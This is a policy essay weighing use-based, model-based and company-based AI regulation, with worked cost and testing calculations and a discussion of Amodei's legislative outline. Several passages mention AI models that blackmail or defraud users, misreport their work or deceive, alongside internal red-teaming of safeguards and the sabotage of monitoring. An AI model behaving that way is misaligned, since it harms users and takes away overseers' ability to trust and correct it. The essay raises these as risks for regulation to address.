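The frameworks do direct some effort towards the listed dangers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, but only for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It says it deliberately keeps its scaling policy focused on catastrophic risks and handles other concerns elsewhere.

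Customers also give developers a reason to work on reliability, and some of that work helps reduce catastrophic risk too. For example, training a model to report its actions truthfully makes it easier to control and more useful to an employer. Improving how a model reads two-column CVs does not reduce catastrophic risk.

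## Should the law target uses, models, companies or several at once?

If rules cover only uses, they leave flaws from a model's training to people who can't fix them. Rules that cover only the most capable models don't help a job applicant whose CV a hiring tool has garbled. The best arguments are for combining rules for the largest developers as companies with rules for products used for sensitive purposes. Even this combination would leave most everyday reliability and honesty to the market unless legislators added requirements for them.

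### The case for regulating uses

The law has traditionally punished harmful conduct and left the underlying technology alone. Perault (2025) argues for the same approach to AI in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Lawmakers don't specially regulate the protocols that carry web pages and email, but people who use them to break the law are still liable. Similarly, hammers can be used as weapons, but lawmakers don't tell manufacturers how to make them.

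Fraud and discrimination are already illegal when the offender uses AI, so Perault would put resources into enforcement, such as training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI. He argues that rules on model development don't directly protect consumers and burden startups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance the way large companies can.

In April 2024, while California was considering SB 1047, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Jeremy Howard argued that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody ever misuses it, any more than the developer of a word processor can (quoted in Willison, 2024). For example, a model can't verify that someone who requests an enthusiastic restaurant review has eaten there. Howard expects that if creators are liable anyway, only big businesses with legal teams will create general-purpose models. He would regulate high-risk applications in areas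 such as healthcare and criminal justice.

Howard is right that developers can't prevent all misuse. That is a reason not to make them liable for every misuse, but the law could still require them to take reasonable precautions. The hammer comparison is weak because a developer can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests, whereas a manufacturer can't make a hammer that is impossible to hit people with. Perault's concern about startups is a good reason to exempt small companies, as the American frontier laws mostly do.

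*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, adds a practical objection to regulating models. According to AI-Radar's summary, anyone can copy a published model at almost no cost, so licences and limits on open weights penalise companies that comply while others get around them. The essay proposes classifying deployments by risk and imposing more duties on the riskier ones. Its objection is convincing for models with public weights but much less so for models that run only on their developers' computers.

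### When buyers can demand a safer model

The *Spectrum* essay also predicts that safety requirements will reach developers through buyers' demands. A hospital that has to show its diagnostic tool is safe will ask the application builder for evidence, and the builder will ask the model developer.

A buyer can only demand a fix for a fault it can find. The software firm in the CV example can find an error that affects 2% of CVs with a few hundred tests, but rare faults are much harder. If *n* tests turn up no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model gives false reasons for its scores less than once in 10,000 answers, it would need

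3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000

tests without a fault. At three minutes each, checking the answers would take 1,500 hours and cost €45,000 at €30 an hour. The firm would have to do it again for the next model, and its staff might not recognise a false reason when they saw one. Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, adds that developers who sell online access charge by the amount of data, which discourages extensive routine testing.

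A customer's bargaining power also affects whether it can get a developer to change a model. A firm that pays €50,000 a year to a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue provides 0.00025% of that revenue. The firm can switch to a rival, but it can't get the developer to retrain a model, though a government or a large bank might be able to.

Use-based laws can help small buyers by making thousands of them ask for the same thing. In the best case, 5,000 builders need the same reliability figures for their technical files, and a developer that publishes those figures wins business. But a developer could instead exclude high-risk uses in its contracts, which is cheaper than improving the model.

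The mechanism also fails when the buyer doesn't suffer the harm, as when a model helps strangers make pathogens.

Job candidates may put more pressure on developers than customers do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice, while customers only sometimes have a similar effect. This is one executive's account of his own company, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises the concern that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in.

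### The case for regulating models

Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that some risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and that regulating them one use at a time can't keep up with new uses (testimony on openparliament.ca). The witness limited this argument to the more extreme risks.

Some of these risks exist before anyone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an advanced AI system that might blackmail or defraud its own users. A rule that holds users responsible for safety makes little sense when they are the potential victims. Amodei similarly argues that the risk of people misusing a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards, and the risk of humans losing control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it.

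Other harms are invisible in any single use. Suppose 5,000 employers use CV tools that run on the same model, which wrongly rejects 1% of applicants who trained abroad. If each employer gets 20 such applicants a year, it will see about one wrongful rejection every five years and have no reason to suspect a pattern. Across all the employers, the tools wrongly reject 1,000 people a year. The model developer could find the pattern by testing the model on many CVs, but the current frontier laws don't require it to look for this kind of harm.

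Critics reply that developers can't foresee how others will use their models. Bronwyn Howell, interviewed by the think tank AEI, says that developers can report what they tested and what the limits are, but don't necessarily control who uses a model later. A 2026 commentary in Fortune argues that no test before release could cover every context or every tool, since some of the tools don't exist yet. It recommends evaluating AI continuously in real use.

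This is a strong objection to relying on a single round of tests, especially for agents that can use new tools. But the law still needs to place duties on developers, because somebody has to retrain the model if continuous evaluation finds that an agent misreports its work.

### The trouble with compute thresholds

A law that covers only certain models usually identifies them by training compute, which tracks capability less well than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research ever showed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to be particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047 meant this threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

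The amount of compute has also become harder to define. Developers once used about 99% of a model's training compute on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. By 2025, industry observers estimated that later training took 10–20% of the total, and many expected that share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a compute threshold must then answer:

- Does the total include compute from a training run that failed and had to restart?
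- If a model keeps learning after release, does running it count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law also cover a cheaper model that the developer trains with that design?

States could differ on whether a given model is covered. A developer could also assemble a powerful system from dozens of small models, none of which reaches the threshold. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example a skilled autonomous agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

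A threshold can also cover too much. In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

A rough calculation supports his concern. Suppose a rented chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and costs $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold would take

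10^25 ÷ (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 7.1 million hours,

or about $14 million. Many startups can raise that much. Legislators can raise the threshold or add a financial test, as California's did when they amended SB 1047 to exclude models that cost less than $100 million in compute. But Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that nobody has yet found a property of models that works better than compute as a trigger.

### Regulating the company

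Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation as an alternative, in which a law applies to a company because of the company's characteristics. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

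They compare AI with banking rather than with drugs. A drug that leaves the factory safe usually stays safe, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank itself. A widely used AI system is more like a bank's products because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how the developer runs the systems around it.

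Regulating companies covers risks that aren't tied to any one model. A foreign government might steal a method for training powerful models, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's models. Legislators also wouldn't have to decide when an altered model counts as new, because a company could report at regular intervals on the dangerous capabilities and tendencies it has found across all its models, with extra reports before major decisions.

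Entity-based rules could also help with honesty. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a law could require developers to publish, and keep up to date, a description of how each publicly available model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such documents voluntarily. The requirement would let outsiders compare a model's behaviour with its developer's promises, though it wouldn't make the model honest.

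A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat a group of related companies as one, and an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

A harder objection is that the rules would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. A developer that spends $300 million might eventually train a model that can help people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient, and warn that strict limits on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

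American law has moved partly in this direction. The state frontier laws combine a compute threshold with duties that cover a company's practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act relies more on spending and comes closer to their design.

### How far use-based rules can reach

In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball disputes the claim, often made by opponents of frontier rules, that use-based regulation is the lighter option. He takes up another writer's point that use-based rules often end up much broader in scope, even though they may sound friendlier to markets.

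His and Ramakrishnan's main example is Texas's HB 1709, which defined a decision as anything that could materially affect someone's access to an opportunity. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan, because the platform's algorithm helps determine who sees the advert. So might an employer that used a language model to draft the job description.

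A use-based law can cost more in total than a frontier law, even if it costs each company less, because it covers many more companies. Suppose a use-based law costs 20,000 employers $10,000 each, while a frontier law costs ten developers $5 million each. The use-based law would cost $200 million in total and the frontier law $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that compliance work tends to move decisions about AI to senior managers, which discourages other staff from finding new uses for it.

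Better drafting can reduce the problem. Colorado's replacement law covers only tools that materially influence an important decision, and the EU exempts some narrow procedural tasks. The two totals also cover different things. The $50 million might help prevent a catastrophe, but it wouldn't find garbled CVs. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim it would. They leave aside narrow systems, such as software for processing insurance claims, and accept that some use-based rules may be justified.

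### Handing the model to the builder

Engler proposed a different solution in 2022, when EU legislators were deciding how the AI Act should treat general-purpose models. A developer that wanted to sell a model for hiring, medicine or another high-risk use would have to hand over the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The company that received it could then take full responsibility for the product.

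The proposal responds to a real weakness of use-based rules, under which builders have to answer for models they can't examine. With its own copy, the software firm could test the model as often as it liked and remove or retrain parts of it. It could also keep using a version that worked, even after the developer retired it, so it wouldn't have to test a replacement from scratch.

Refusals would suffer, however, because a developer that hands over its model loses much the same controls as one that publishes the weights. Theft also becomes more likely. If 100 builders each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is

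1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Engler concedes that his proposal probably makes misuse "mildly worse". He argues that no model-level intervention can prevent harms such as deepfake pornography, and that governments and online platforms have to deal with them. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now. Developers can now prevent much misuse when they keep a model on their own computers, and his proposal would give up that advantage. For a model that could help with weapons, "mildly" greatly understates how much worse misuse could become.

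Full responsibility also wouldn't give a small firm the skills to use its new access. The firm could find more of the model's reading errors, but few builders employ people who can check a model's internal workings for signs of deception. The EU's postponed handover rules offer a safer compromise because they include technical access for testing without requiring the developer to give up the model. Legislators could extend that access to every builder of a high-risk product, including those that rent only a model.

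### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for laws on frontier AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for severe risks. The government could block a release, internal use or further training.
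3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The outline combines rules on models with rules on companies. For its fifth part, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). A model that crossed a threshold would need matching safeguards before its developer could continue. This rewards a developer for making its model safer, whereas a limit on compute only slows the developer down.

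Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by hindering competitors. Fixed costs can put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. If testing and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Parekh describes the power to block training as close to a licence to train, which could also favour companies that already have good relations with the regulator.

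Other parts of the outline are hard to reconcile with the charge. A company seeking protection would normally want one lenient federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability. Under the outline, the government could also stop Anthropic's own training runs. The low compute threshold in Anthropic's October draft supports Sacks better, though legislators could fix that by covering only companies that spend very large amounts.

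Sacks's position differs from use-based regulation because it leaves safety to developers. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports that he said in September that it was up to developers to make AI safe and that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic". This approach relies on every leading company choosing to be careful. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, replies that one reckless company could endanger the public even if most others operated safely. Anthropic's conduct suggests that voluntary restraint has limits. It has adopted a 14-day waiting period before a new model can help with research on future ones, while the legal waiting period that Amodei suggests would last 60 to 90 days.

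Amodei also has critics who want tougher regulation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay, Karpf (2026) objected to Amodei's comparison between bank supervisors and METR's monitoring of Anthropic. Karpf argued that banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, which METR can't. The November outline partly meets this objection by giving the government power to block a model.

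Legislation may still be some time away. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

### What each design predicts

The designs would give companies different reasons to invest in robustness, honesty and refusals. The table assumes that regulators enforce each one reasonably well.

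| Design | Robustness | Honesty | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on uses | Builders test and repair products; developers fix faults that buyers can measure | More warnings and labels; false explanations often remain | Better for misuse specific to a product; little change for weapons |
| Rules on models | Safeguards resist attack better; ordinary errors remain | More testing for deception that could cause a catastrophe | Stronger in models above the threshold |
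| Rules on large companies | Same as for models, plus better security and internal monitoring | More reporting of deceptive tendencies; published standards of behaviour if the law requires them | Stronger at large companies; unchanged at small ones |
| Handing over the model | Builders can test more thoroughly and keep a version that works | Specialist builders may find more problems; most lack the skills | Weaker, because builders can remove them |
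| Voluntary restraint | Depends on customers | Depends on reputation | Only as strong as at the least careful developer |

Combining rules on companies with rules on uses would cover more of the table than any single design, and Laufer and colleagues' formal model gives a reason to regulate both ends of the supply chain. But a second set of rules helps only if it covers what the first one misses. The EU already has rules for both models and uses, and still doesn't require a developer to fix a model that misreads CVs or guesses when it should indicate uncertainty.

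A better combination would use spending to decide which developers to cover and capability tests to decide how strict their safeguards must be. Companies couldn't avoid the rules by training smaller models or, if the law also required outside testing, by declining to look for dangerous capabilities.

Legislators could then require the same developers to publish how consistently their models answer repeated questions and how often the models' confident answers are correct. Builders could use these figures to choose a model, which would extend the *Spectrum* essay's mechanism to more faults. The cost would be small for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that governments have few technical experts, and a regulator checking everyday reliability would have less time for weapons and loss of control. Giving the work to a separate agency or a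 standards body would reduce that problem.
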